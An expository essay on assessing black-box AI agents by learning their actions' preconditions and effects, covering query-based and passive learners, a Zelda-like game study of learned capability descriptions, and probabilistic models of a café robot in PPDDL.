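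Some questions stay open no matter how many successful actions are recorded. Suppose a record shows the agent loading a package, and at(p, l) goes from true to false. Two of the seven combinations fit this observation. Both delete the fact, but only one requires it beforehand. If the package has to be there, the agent will never succeed without it, so successes alone cannot rule out the combination that lacks this requirement. To rule it out, somebody has to try loading an absent package and see the attempt fail.

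A passive learner therefore needs a policy for cases that its records don't settle. The program in Stern and Juba's *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) learns a conservative model from successful plans. Any plan based on this model is certain to work, but a planner using it may find no plan for a task that the agent could do. This is sensible for a planner that must not fail, but it seems less suitable for telling people what an agent can do, because users would read every unnecessary precondition as a real limit. The approach in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) keeps track of all the models that fit the demonstrations and can use them to build either a cautious model or an optimistic one. Records of failed attempts help to improve the optimistic model.

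Verma and colleagues compared their algorithm with FAMA, a passive learner from *Learning action models with minimal observability* (Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia, 2019). FAMA also turns learning into a planning problem. Some steps in its plans write preconditions and effects into a model, and others check that the finished model can reproduce the recorded behaviour. It can learn even if the records contain only the first and last states and none of the actions.

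For the comparison, FAMA received randomly generated records, each with a starting state, three actions and a final state. The interrogation algorithm took less time per query and settled on the correct model. FAMA sometimes got close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy then fluctuated as more records arrived, so someone who did not know that model could not have told when to stop. FAMA ran out of memory on Freecell and another large domain, and produced a faulty planning problem for Logistics. It also could not learn the Termes domain, in which some actions require a fact to be false, because it assumes that no action has such a precondition.

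The comparison is not quite even, because Aineto and colleagues designed FAMA for situations in which much of the behaviour is hidden, whereas the interrogation algorithm chooses its own tests and receives the complete state after each one. The result mostly shows the value of choosing the tests. In *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning*, Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues (2021) likewise point out that records of random behaviour are unlikely to include the specific situations that reveal some preconditions.

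Their own program, OLAM, is also an active learner, but it doesn't need anyone to place the agent in a chosen state. It starts by assuming that each action requires every fact that could be relevant, and removes a fact from the requirements whenever the action succeeds without it. It uses the model it has so far to plan a route to a state where it could learn something new, and goes there. This would suit a robot that nobody can reset, but some of OLAM's guarantees cover only the situations that the agent can reach from where it ends up.

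Passive learning has improved a good deal since 2021. Gösgens and colleagues describe an algorithm, SIFT, that learns correct STRIPS models from only sequences of action names and their arguments, if the sequences are varied enough. Its input contains no states, so it has to invent the predicates. In a small delivery domain, for example, it can work out that a move makes some property true of the new cell and false of the old one. A person would recognise this property as the agent's location. Passive learners can therefore produce correct models, despite what the comparison with FAMA might suggest. But the invented predicates, like the bottle robot's symbols, have no names, whereas the interrogation algorithm starts from words the user already knows.

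### Telling causes from coincidences

Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, give another reason to prefer tests to records. Suppose a delivery robot has only ever handled blue crates. A program that learns from the robot's records may conclude that a crate has to be blue for the robot to handle it. A tester can check this by giving the robot a crate of another colour.

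Some passive learners avoid this mistake by dropping every precondition that no action can change, assuming it is probably background. This would remove the colour of the crates, but not if the domain includes an action for painting them. It could also remove a real precondition. Records can also fail to show a condition at all. If every recorded trip was within one city, nobody can tell from the records whether a truck can drive to another.

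In the theory of causation that Verma and Srivastava use, a fact causes a result if both occurred, if changing the fact while holding certain others fixed would have changed the result, and if no smaller part of the fact would have been enough. The interrogation algorithm intervenes by varying the starting state to find the preconditions, and by varying which actions the agent carries out to find the effects. Sometimes it can't change one fact alone. For instance, moving a package away from l1 also makes it true that the package is somewhere else.

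Verma and Srivastava prove that the learned model contains all of the causal relationships in the agent's real model and no others. The proof builds on the earlier theorem that the algorithm recovers the agent's model, so it needs the same assumptions. On this interpretation, a precondition in the learned model affects whether the action works, whereas one learned from records might only have been true each time the action was recorded.

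Verma and Srivastava also consider a more direct question, which requires the agent to report which precondition was missing when an action failed. With such answers, two queries per action would be enough, one that is sure to fail and one that succeeds, so Logistics would need 12 queries instead of 68. However, the agent would need to know its own preconditions, and one that learns only by trying might have to attempt the action in every possible state before it could answer. The original queries are much easier for the agent to answer, since it only has to run a short plan. Verma and Srivastava analyse this trade-off mathematically but did not test the new queries experimentally.

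### Updating the description when the agent changes

A correct description can become wrong after a software update, a repair or further learning. Questioning the agent again from the beginning would work, but most of the answers would probably be the same. Nayyar and colleagues developed differential assessment, which starts from the old description and a short record of the updated agent's behaviour, and limits the questions to the parts that may have changed.

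The paper's example is a rover that collects rock samples. Before an update, it can take a sample if its battery is at least half full, but afterwards it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know about the change would keep sending it to collect samples without enough charge.

New abilities are fairly easy to notice. If the agent is recorded doing something that the old description rules out, the description must be wrong at that point. Lost abilities are harder to notice, because a record of successful behaviour doesn't include what the agent can no longer do. Nayyar and colleagues solve this by having the agent always take the shortest route to its goal, then computing the shortest plan for the same task under the old description. If the old plan is shorter than what the agent did, the agent has lost an ability that the plan relied on. The method finds the first action where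 the two sequences differ, marks everything in the old description of that action as doubtful, and checks it with the interrogation algorithm's queries.

Nayyar and colleagues tested this on six competition domains, with a ten-step record for each. They made the "old" descriptions by randomly altering the correct ones. When half of the slots had changed, their method needed an average of 6.5 queries for Gripper, while the original algorithm needed 15 to reach the same accuracy. For Termes the figures were 27 and 115, and for Rovers, the largest domain, 61 and 316. The number of queries grew with the amount of change.

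Differential assessment can be less accurate than the original algorithm, which always produced a completely correct model, because it doesn't recheck a slot unless something in the record casts doubt on it. In five of the six domains, its models were at least 70% accurate even when more than half of the slots had changed. In the worst case, with every slot changed, accuracy could be as low as 50%. Suppose an update alters how a delivery agent unloads packages, but none of the ten recorded steps involved unloading. The method would keep the old description of unloading and present it alongside the parts it had checked. A user could reduce this risk by recording more behaviour, especially of the most important actions, or by starting again after a large update. Nayyar and colleagues leave open how large an update has to be to make starting again worthwhile.

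## Describing a video-game agent's capabilities to people

The interrogation algorithm starts from a list of the agent's actions. This suits a delivery agent with commands like load_truck, because customers would use much the same words. But a game-playing agent's actions are keystrokes, and someone could learn what every key does without finding out whether the agent can win the game. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2022), Verma and colleagues describe iCaML, a program that discovers an agent's capabilities as well as their preconditions and effects. They then ran a study of whether the descriptions helped people.

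Users often don't know what to ask, which is one reason to discover an agent's capabilities rather than wait for questions. *Learning User-Interpretable Descriptions of Black-Box AI System Capabilities* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021), another version of the same paper, gives the example of a self-driving car that keeps too close to the kerb, whose owner may not think to ask about kerbs until the car has hit one.

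### Keys and capabilities

The main example is the Zelda-like game mentioned earlier, in which the hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, get a key and leave through a locked door. The agent sees the screen as pixels and acts by pressing one of five keyboard keys. W, A, S and D turn Link up, left, down and right, or move him one cell if he already faces that way and nothing blocks him. E picks up the key, defeats Ganon or opens the door, depending on what Link is facing.

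A reader who knows all this still has to work out which goals the agent can achieve. The list of keys is also the same for every agent that plays the game. An expert player and a program that presses keys at random can both press W, A, S, D and E, and differ only in how they choose between them.

The user's vocabulary for the game has seven predicates. They cover where objects are, which cells have walls and which are empty, whether Link has the key, whether he has escaped, whether Ganon is alive, and whether Link is next to Ganon, the key or the door. This is one of the capabilities that iCaML learned, with the variables renamed:

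```
(:capability c4
  :parameters (?p ?m ?pcell ?mcell)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?pcell) (at ?m ?mcell)
                     (next_to ?m) (alive ?m))
  :effect (and (not (alive ?m)) (not (next_to ?m))
               (not (at ?m ?mcell)) (clear ?mcell)))
```

A person would call this capability "defeat Ganon", but the program numbers the capabilities it finds instead of naming them. In English, its description is the earlier rule for beating a monster in a neighbouring cell, with the added effect that the player is no longer next to the monster.

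The effects don't mention the player's own cell, so by the STRIPS convention Link stays in it. The English version that Verma and colleagues showed people lists the four effects but omits this. A reader who doesn't know the convention might think Link steps into Ganon's cell.

The description also omits the direction Link is facing, because the vocabulary has no predicate for it. But E only works on Ganon if Link is facing him, so the keystrokes for c4 vary depending on whether Link has to turn first.

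### Finding capabilities in recorded play

The program first gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a state to reach, and records every state the agent passes through. It then uses the abstraction function to translate each recorded state into the user's vocabulary. When consecutive states have the same translation, it keeps only one. Each remaining change from one translated state to the next is a candidate capability.

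Verma and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides with a recording of four keystrokes. At the start, Link is in cell (6,3) and Ganon is next to him in cell (5,3).

| Key | What happens in the game | What changes in the user's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| S | Link faces down | nothing |
| A | Link faces left, towards Ganon | nothing |
| E | Link defeats Ganon | Ganon is no longer alive, in (5,3) or next to Link |
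| A | Link walks into the empty cell | Link is in (5,3) and no longer in (6,3) |

The recording has five detailed states but only three different translations, so it yields two candidate capabilities. The first took three keystrokes and the second took one.

As in passive learning, the effects of a candidate are the facts that changed. It is harder to learn the preconditions from the recording. The capability can't require any fact to be different from how it was beforehand, but many facts were true when Link defeated Ganon, including the positions of the key and the door, and most of them probably made no difference.

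Next, the program replaces the objects with variables. It puts the facts in a fixed order and numbers the objects as they appear, so Ganon might be 1, Link 2, Link's cell 3 and Ganon's cell 4. An object keeps its number throughout the description. If another recording shows Link defeating Ganon in a different part of the grid, the two numbered descriptions match and the program merges them into one lifted capability.

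Every step to a new cell changes an "at" fact, so this procedure alone would make "walk one cell" a capability. The six capabilities that Verma and colleagues showed to people are mostly larger: go next to Ganon, go next to the key, go next to the door, defeat Ganon, pick up the key and open the door. Single steps are presumably missing because the program also lets users list the properties they care about, and focuses on capabilities that help to achieve them. If so, the list of capabilities depends on someone's judgement about what is interesting, as well as on the agent and the vocabulary.

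### Completing the descriptions with waypoints

Descriptions based on recordings are incomplete. For example, if a capability makes a fact true but that fact was already true in every recording, the program misses the effect. The program therefore questions the agent, using the interrogation algorithm to find distinguishing queries, whose plans are now sequences of capabilities.

The delivery agent could run such a sequence directly, but the game agent can't, because it has no command for "defeat Ganon". The program can't translate the capability into a fixed series of keystrokes either, since the right keys depend on where Link is and which way he is facing. Instead, it uses the unfinished descriptions to work out which facts should hold after each capability. These intermediate states are called waypoints. The program turns each waypoint into a detailed game state and queries the agent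 on whether it can get from each one to the next. The agent tries each stretch in the simulator in its own way and returns yes or no.

Suppose the program is deciding whether c4 requires the monster to be alive or dead. The starting state has Link next to a living Ganon, and the waypoint is the same state without Ganon. The agent reaches the waypoint, which would have been impossible if c4 required a dead monster, so the program discards that candidate. Another example in the slides tests what happens if Link goes to the door and tries to open it without the key. The agent reaches the first waypoint, next to the door, but not the second, so the program records that the agent carried out one capability and then failed.

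Turning a list of facts back into a game state requires a procedure that fills in missing details. The facts don't specify which way Link is facing, for example, so the procedure has to choose a direction. The tutorial slides *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Srivastava and Verma, 2025) include these procedures, called samplers, among the method's inputs. Somebody therefore has to supply code that translates pixels into facts and facts into pixels. But the agent only has to try to reach a given state, so a manufacturer could give testers access to a simulator and keep the rest of its software private.

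### When the descriptions are reliable

Verma and colleagues prove several properties of the finished descriptions, assuming that the game is deterministic and fully visible and that the vocabulary can express the agent's capabilities. One is that the descriptions are maximally consistent, which means that they account for every change in the recordings and that adding any condition or effect would contradict something an agent compatible with those recordings could do. For example, the program wouldn't add "Link has the key" to the preconditions of c4 just because Link had it each time.

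Maximal consistency prevents the program from adding unsupported details. Users will probably care more about whether the agent can do what the description states, which Verma and colleagues call realizability. Write f for the abstraction function and f⁻¹(s̃) for all the detailed states that have the same translation s̃. A capability c is realizable if

for every s̃ that satisfies pre(c), and every detailed state s in f⁻¹(s̃), some sequence of primitive actions leads from s to a state that matches the result of c in s̃

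The word "every" makes this requirement hard to meet. The user sees only the facts in s̃, so the capability has to work from all the detailed states that match those facts, including those that nobody tested.

The proof extends from the tested states to the others by assuming local connectivity, which means that the agent can get from any detailed state to any other with the same translation. Suppose the agent once went from state s to state s′ by defeating Ganon, and is now in state t, which has the same translation as s. It can go from t to s and then do what it did before. In the Zelda-like game, two states with the same translation differ only in which way Link is facing. Link can always turn, so local connectivity holds even though the vocabulary has no word for direction.

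If the game were changed so that Link could defeat monsters only by shooting them and had a single arrow, local connectivity would fail. The vocabulary has no word for arrows, so the states with and without the arrow look the same to the user, but Link can't get the arrow back after shooting it at a wall. If the recordings and tests covered only situations in which Link still had his arrow, the program could learn c4 as before. A reader would then conclude that in a room with two monsters, Link can defeat one, walk over to the other and defeat it too, when in fact he would have no arrow left for the second. Adding a predicate has_arrow would solve the problem, because the description could then require has_arrow before the shot and delete it afterwards. Adding a shop that sold arrows would also solve it, since the definition of local connectivity lets the agent pass through other states on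 the way.

A capability is supposed to be something the agent achieves through its own planning or learned behaviour, but realizability requires only that a suitable sequence of keystrokes exists, not that the agent would find it. Suppose an agent knows how to attack Ganon from the left but wanders off when it starts on his right. c4 would still be realizable, because the keystrokes for winning from the right exist. The waypoint questions do depend on what the agent itself manages to do, and one that started Link on the right would expose the weakness, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask it.

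The last theorem is about completeness. If the random recordings go on forever and every capability has some chance of appearing in them, then with probability 1 the program finds every capability that the vocabulary can express. Real recordings are finite, and the program lists only capabilities that appear in them. If "open the door" isn't on the list, the agent may be unable to open doors, or it may never have needed to during the recordings.

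### Tests on four games

Verma and colleagues tried the program on four games from the General Video Game AI framework, a collection of simple grid games for testing agents. One was the Zelda-like game. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the player combines ingredients in the right order, and some of the ingredients may be behind a locked door. In Escape, the player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to some cheese. In Snowman, the player assembles a snowman from three pieces and can carry only one at a time.

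Each game had two kinds of agent. Search agents answered each waypoint question with A*, an algorithm that explores possible moves until it finds a route. Policy agents followed fixed rules for which key to press in each state. The program needed more questions on larger grids with both kinds of agent. It also almost always needed more questions for policy agents than for search agents, because many questions failed when their waypoints didn't fit the routes that the policy agents' rules produced. Each question took less time with a policy agent, which only had to follow its rules, than with a search agent, which explored the possibilities exhaustively.

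Unlike the delivery experiments, the games had no known model to compare the results with, so Verma and colleagues checked that every change in the recordings was an instance of some learned capability. They found no exceptions in any of the four games. This is a fairly weak test, because the program had built its descriptions from the same recordings. It would reveal a description too narrow to cover what the agent did, but not one that overstated what the agent could do, as in the example with the arrow. A stronger test would put the agent in new states that satisfy a capability's precondition and count how often it succeeds.

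The researchers wrote the policy agents' rules by hand. The method treats every agent as a black box, so it should also work for an agent trained to play, but the experiments didn't include one. A short list of preconditions might not capture how trained agents behave, since they often act well in familiar situations and oddly in others.

### The user study

For their user study, Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly divided them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda-like game. One group then read descriptions of the five keys, and the other read descriptions of the six learned capabilities. Nobody received training, and the descriptions were in English rather than PDDL. A template turned each predicate into a phrase, so the capability group read lists of what must be true before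 a capability is used and what is true afterwards. The descriptions of the keys had a similar "if this, then that" form.

Participants first chose a short summary for each description, from five options for a key or eight for a capability. They then answered five questions about which sequence would get Link from the situation in a starting picture of the game to the one in an ending picture. A sixth question contained its own answer, to catch people who weren't paying attention, and the researchers threw out the responses of anyone who got it wrong.

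The analysis covers 41 people in the key group and 43 in the capability group. The paper reports 23 discarded responses, which would leave 85 people rather than 84, but this discrepancy is too small to matter. The two groups lost similar numbers, 13 and 11, so the screening probably didn't favour either.

The capability group answered more questions correctly and took less time. Student's t-test on the average times gave a p-value below 0.05 for each of the five questions, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the groups didn't really differ. The researchers don't report a test for accuracy, and they show the scores and times only in a chart, without the figures, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge precisely.

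The summaries separately tested whether people understood the descriptions. All 43 people in the capability group chose the intended summary for four of the six capabilities. For "go next to the door", 91% did, and the rest chose "go next to the wall". For "pick up the key", 84% did, and the rest chose "break the key". Perhaps they noticed that the key was no longer in its cell but overlooked that Link now had it. These are good results for people with no training, but participants could work out some answers by elimination because six of the eight options were correct for one capability each.

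### What the study supports

The two groups read the same questions but chose from different options. In one example, an option for the keystroke group was a string of 13 keystrokes, which a participant had to trace across the grid while remembering that some of them only turn Link. The capability group chose between sequences of steps such as going next to the key and picking it up. Tracing 13 keystrokes takes longer even for someone who understands the agent perfectly, so the difference in time may reflect the length of the options more than how well each group understood the agent.

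It is also hard to tell how much the preconditions and effects helped. The survey told participants that it would refer to each capability by the summary they had chosen, so most of them answered the five questions using phrases like "defeat Ganon", which the researchers had written. They had also read in the rules that Link must defeat Ganon, get the key and enter the door. A person who had seen only the rules and the six phrases might have done just as well. A third group given the phrases but not the lists of preconditions and effects would have shown whether the lists added anything. McDermott's worry about names applies here, and a name could mislead as well as help, since anyone who had chosen "break the key" presumably had to plan with that phrase.

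Keystrokes are also a weak baseline, because few companies would explain a product to buyers by listing motor commands. They would write a paragraph or show a video, and the study included neither. A developer could have written "Link can walk up to things, fight Ganon when next to him, and use the key to open the door", and people would probably have understood that at least as well as the templated lists. The stronger argument for the learned descriptions is that they come from tests of the agent, whereas a developer's paragraph may be out of date or wrong. The study measured how easily people could use the descriptions, not how far they could rely on them, so it doesn't test that argument.

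Verma and Srivastava (2024), in *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems*, summarise the finding as an advantage over reasoning with primitive actions. The evidence supports that narrower claim reasonably well, but whether preconditions and effects are better than other formal languages is a separate question. Srivastava and Verma's 2025 tutorial lists alternatives, such as temporal logic, which can express rules about what must always or eventually happen. The tutorial leaves for future work how interpretable each language is and which one suits a given user.

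The game was also simpler than most settings where people would want such descriptions. Everything was visible, and Verma and colleagues had modified the games so that the monsters stood still and every key had a predictable result. If Ganon could move, he might walk away while Link was still turning, and c4 would be right only some of the time. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) later extended capability discovery to settings where results are uncertain.

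## A café robot whose actions can fail

Every key press in the Zelda-like game had a predictable result, but a robot arm's actions rarely do. Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, describe a robot that carries plates and cans around a café. It may fail to pick something up, and it may run out of charge. Their program learns the possible outcomes of using each capability and how often each one occurs, and describes them in PPDDL.

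### Three outcomes for one capability

The robot's vocabulary has five predicates. They cover where the robot is, where each item is, whether the arm is empty, what the robot is holding and whether it has charge. The paper's description of picking something up amounts to this, with shorter variable names and the conditions in a different order:

```
(:capability pick-item
  :parameters (?l ?i)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?l) (at ?l ?i)
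                     (has-charge) (empty-arm))
  :effect (probabilistic
            0.7 (and (holding ?i) (not (at ?l ?i))
                     (not (empty-arm)))
            0.2 (not (has-charge))
            0.1 (and)))
```

The precondition works as it did for load_truck. The effects are now a list of possible outcomes, and exactly one happens each time. The robot picks up the item 70% of the time, loses its charge and leaves the item where it was 20% of the time, and changes nothing 10% of the time. In PPDDL, the empty "(and)" on the last line means no change.

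Younes and Littman (2004), in *PPDDL1.0*, defined the language for the first planning competition with a probabilistic track. If outcome i of action a has probability pᵢ, additions addᵢ and deletions delᵢ, then the probability of reaching state s′ from s is

P(s′ | s, a) = the sum of pᵢ over every i for which (s − delᵢ) ∪ addᵢ = s′

Plain STRIPS is the special case in which each action has one outcome, with probability 1. The formula depends only on the current state and the action, so what the robot did earlier makes no difference. After a failed attempt that changed nothing, the next attempt has the same 70% chance. The 70% figure would be wrong for the second attempt if the first failed because the can was stuck to the table.

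It also matters that the three outcomes share one list, because PPDDL treats separate "probabilistic" lists in the same action as independent. If picking up the item and losing charge were in separate lists, the robot would do both 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.2), which the description above rules out.

Suppose a customer wants a can, and the robot keeps trying as long as it has charge. Write q for the chance that it eventually succeeds. It succeeds at once with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.1 it is back where it started, so

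q = 0.7 + 0.1q, which gives q = 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78

The other 22% of the time, the robot loses its charge first. The paper's example names only picking up, placing and moving as capabilities, and none of them restores charge, so somebody would have to help. The risk accumulates with each item, so even if moving and placing always work, the robot has only about a 28% chance of clearing five items from a table without running out of charge.

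In a deterministic description, the robot either can pick up items or can't. An owner who read that it could would expect it to clear the table, while one who read that it couldn't would leave it in the cupboard, even though it picks up a single can more than three times out of four. What planning researchers call a non-deterministic description lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities. It would be true, but it would be the same for a robot that loses its charge on one attempt in five and one that does so on one in ten thousand.

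### When a planner can ignore the odds

Owners need the probabilities, but the planner that won the 2004 competition ignored them. It kept only the most likely outcome of each action, used an ordinary planner to make a plan, followed the plan until something unexpected happened, and then planned again from there (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007, *FF-Replan*). Replacing uncertain actions with certain ones is called determinization. For pick-item, the 2004 winner would keep the successful outcome and drop the other two.

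A later version of FF-Replan turns each possible outcome of an action into a separate action. The planner can then choose "pick up the can and succeed" without ever having to choose "pick up the can and lose charge". Yoon and colleagues ran this version on the problems from the 2006 competition, and it did better than the official winner.

*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) attributes the 2004 result mainly to the choice of problems, many of which were classical puzzles with noise added. In the noisy blocks world, for example, a dropped block lands on the table and the agent can pick it up again. FF-Replan did much worse when a mistake was permanent. In one problem, a driver had to choose between a route with spare tyres and a route without. FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 attempts, while another planner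 succeeded in all 30.

Verma and colleagues tested a similar driving agent, and the extended version of their paper includes its PPDDL file. Each move has a 0.8 chance of causing a flat tyre, and a car with a flat can't leave unless there is a spare where it stopped. The short route takes two moves and passes through a place with no spare, so the car reaches the goal only 20% of the time. It always gets there by a four-move detour that has a spare at every stop.

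A planner that can choose its outcomes takes the short route, because it can choose not to get a flat tyre, and two moves are fewer than four. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome plans as if every move causes a flat, so it takes the detour. It avoids the short route only because a flat is more likely than not. If the chance of a flat were 0.4, the same planner would ignore flats and take the short route, which would then fail 40% of the time.

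In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiébaux (2007) responded to FF-Replan's success by asking which problems are "probabilistically interesting", meaning that a planner does worse on them if it treats uncertain actions as deterministic. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions. There must be more than one way to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which way it goes. At some point, the agent must also face two choices that could both still lead to the goal, one of which is more likely than the other to lead to a dead end.

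Their example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it has a 40% chance of a fatal fall, while anyone who calls for help is certain to get the ladder back. FF-Replan's original method expects the climb to succeed and chooses it because it takes fewer steps. (In Thiébaux and Little's file for the problem (2008), the story at the top gives the odds as 50-50 and the code gives 0.4, so even a description this short can disagree with its English version.)

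One fix is to give each outcome a cost equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so that less likely outcomes have higher costs. The successful climb then has a cost of about 0.51, and calling for help has a cost of zero. This method gives the right answer in the roof example, but it can fail in other problems because it finds only the single most probable sequence of events and ignores the other ways a plan could succeed.

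Determinization can also waste time when there is no dead end. *POrTAL* (2025), which describes a robot planner partly based on FF-Replan, gives the example of a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. The best plan is to check the table on the way to the desk, but FF-Replan generally goes to the desk first and turns back if the cup isn't there. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, propose a compromise in which the planner prepares for a limited number of exceptions, such as one flat tyre per trip, and ignores any beyond that.

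Fetching a can isn't an interesting problem for the café robot by Little and Thiébaux's conditions. Losing charge is a dead end, but if the robot can get the can only by picking it up, no choice makes the dead end less likely. A planner that ignored the probabilities would still choose the right action. The café's owner, however, can also fetch the can herself. Only one of her two options can leave the robot without charge in the middle of the room, so her problem meets all three conditions. FF-Replan's success is therefore weak evidence that people can do without the probabilities.

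### Learning what can happen, and then how often

Verma and colleagues call their learning program QACE, for query-based autonomous capability estimation. It takes much the same inputs as the interrogation algorithm, with capabilities in place of actions. iCaML discovered the game agent's capabilities, but someone has to give QACE the names of the capabilities, such as pick-item.

Probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible models. QACE makes the search finite by first learning a non-deterministic description and adding the probabilities afterwards. In the first stage, it fills in one slot at a time using distinguishing queries, as the interrogation algorithm does.

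A fixed list of steps is a poor test when an unlucky result from the first step can make the second impossible, so QACE's queries instead give the robot a policy, a set of rules for what to do in each situation. In one example from the paper, the robot starts at a table with a can, a plate and a bowl. If its arm is empty and there is an item on the table, it should pick the item up. If it is holding something, it should go to the dishwasher, unless it is already there, and put the item in. Each query also includes a stopping condition, a limit on the number of steps, and a number of repetitions, which was five in the experiments.

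QACE finds these policies with PRP, an existing planner for non-deterministic problems. Given two candidate descriptions, PRP searches for a policy that, whichever outcomes occur, reaches a point where they disagree. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) explains that planners like PRP rely on determinization, which turns every outcome into a separate action. If the goal can't be reached from a state even in this optimistic version of the problem, that state is a dead end, and the planner can avoid it.

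As with the delivery agent, a failed attempt reveals a precondition only if all the other preconditions hold. Finding a state where they all hold can take exponentially long in the worst case. QACE saves time by exploring with capabilities it has already learned, and only when their preconditions hold, which avoids simulating attempts that can't work.

To learn effects, QACE repeats the policy and records a change as possible if it happens at least once. In the second stage, it estimates the probability of each outcome as the fraction of attempts in which it occurred. If the robot picked up the item in 35 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 0.7.

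According to the extended version, the number of trials for each capability is at least twice the number of predicates times the number of repetitions. For the café robot, the minimum is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. Fifty trials are almost certain to reveal an outcome that happens 20% of the time. But an outcome that happens 1% of the time has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of never appearing, and for a robot that carries glasses, the rare outcomes may be the most damaging. The estimates are also imprecise. If the robot lost its charge in 10 of 50 trials, the description would give a probability of 0.2, but the true figure could easily be between about 0.11 and 0.33. More repetitions would help with both problems, but PPDDL has no standard place to record how many there were.

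### What counts as a correct description

Verma and colleagues define correctness in terms of transitions, each consisting of a state, a capability and a resulting state. A learned model is sound if the robot can make every transition the model allows, and complete if the model allows every transition the robot can make. The bottle robot's description, in which driving to the cupboard sometimes flipped the light switch, was unsound because the robot never did this. The extended version shows pick-item without probabilities, and this description is incomplete, presumably for simplicity. It lists success and loss of charge as outcomes but omits the attempt that changes nothing.

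A sound and complete model can still have the wrong probabilities, so the researchers also measure variational distance. They collect a set D of test transitions from the robot and compute

δ = (1/|D|) × the sum, over every transition (s, c, s′) in D, of |P_robot(s′ | s, c) − P_model(s′ | s, c)|

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three outcomes of pick-item, instead of the correct 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In a large sample of attempts, about 70% succeed and 20% drain the charge. The model's probability is off by 0.1 for each of these attempts and correct for the remaining 10%, so the distance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

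The distance is an average over what usually happens, so it is not very sensitive to rare outcomes. If the robot breaks the item once in a hundred attempts and the model counts those attempts as successes, the distance is only about 0.007, which would look like zero on most charts. Completeness is the stricter test here, since the model fails it by leaving out a single possible breakage.

Verma and colleagues prove that the non-deterministic description QACE learns is sound, and that it is also complete if the vocabulary has every predicate the robot's real model needs. If the vocabulary is too small, the preconditions and effects QACE finds are still real, but it may miss others. The proof treats an effect as found if it appears in any repetition, so in practice completeness also depends on enough repetitions for every outcome to appear.

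The theorem about probabilities also requires identifiability, which means there must be at least one state from which each outcome leads to a recognisably different result. For example, the café robot might also be able to wipe tables, with a 90% chance of making the table clean and a 10% chance of changing nothing. If the table is already clean, an observer can't tell which outcome occurred. The outcomes look different on a dirty table, so the capability meets the condition, but only trials on dirty tables help estimate the 90% figure. If the effects are identifiable and the vocabulary is complete, the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of repetitions grows without limit.

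### Five agents and a rival learner

The researchers tested QACE on five simulated agents. The extended version gives their sizes.

| Agent | Predicates | Capabilities | Example of an uncertain result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café robot | 5 | 4 | Picking up an item can fail or use up the charge |
| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 | Handling a delicate box can destroy it |
| Driving agent | 4 | 2 | A move can cause a flat tyre |
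| First responder | 13 | 10 | A victim's recovery varies with the place of treatment |
| Lift controller | 12 | 10 | Moving between lifts on the same floor has an uncertain result |

(The paper's own example names only three of the café robot's four capabilities.)

The café robot is the most informative case because the other four agents come from planning competitions and so, like the delivery agents in the earlier experiments, fit the language from the start. The robot's simulator stores the coordinates and orientation of every object, and a motion planner works out new arm movements each time the robot picks something up. Five true-or-false predicates were still enough for QACE to describe the robot with a variational distance close to zero. The distance was also close to zero for the other four agents.

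On those four agents, Verma and colleagues compared QACE with GLIB, a program that learns by choosing goals far from its starting point and trying to reach them. They couldn't run GLIB on the café robot because the robot's planning system was incompatible with it. Both programs learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and the test problems had about twice as many.

QACE reached its final model much sooner than GLIB for three of the four agents. It also needed at most 4% as many samples as GLIB-G, the version that learns about particular objects, to reach the accuracy at which GLIB-G stopped improving. When GLIB-G learned something wrong, it tended to get stuck making and following the same plan. GLIB-L, the version that learns general rules, spent so long choosing goals that it ran out of time on the larger agents after only a few samples.

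GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot. The researchers attribute this to the agent having only two capabilities, and the result of one is certain, so a few observations are enough. But the warehouse robot has four capabilities, and the description better fits the driving agent in the table, so it is unclear why GLIB did better on the warehouse robot.

GLIB's models have a different form from QACE's, so the researchers compared them using an approximate measure. For each of 3,500 test transitions, they sampled a result from the model's probabilities and counted how often it differed from the actual result. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would differ in 46% of pick-item cases, because two independent attempts have the same outcome only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The measure can rank two learners, but its values don't show how wrong a description is.

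These experiments provide good evidence that a program can learn such a description efficiently. Unlike the video game experiments, they had no human participants, so they don't show whether a café owner who reads "0.2" would arrange for someone to be nearby with a charger.

### Outside events and the switch to RDDL

QACE uses only part of PPDDL. Each capability has a single list of conditions that must all hold, so the description can't express that the robot needs either an empty arm or a free tray. Each capability also has one fixed set of probabilities, which is the same for a can and a wine glass. PPDDL can make probabilities depend on the situation by putting probabilistic effects inside conditional ones. Younes and colleagues give the example of a coffee-delivery robot that has an 80% chance of handing over the coffee if the robot is in the office and an 80% chance of losing it if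 the robot is somewhere else. QACE doesn't learn effects of this kind.

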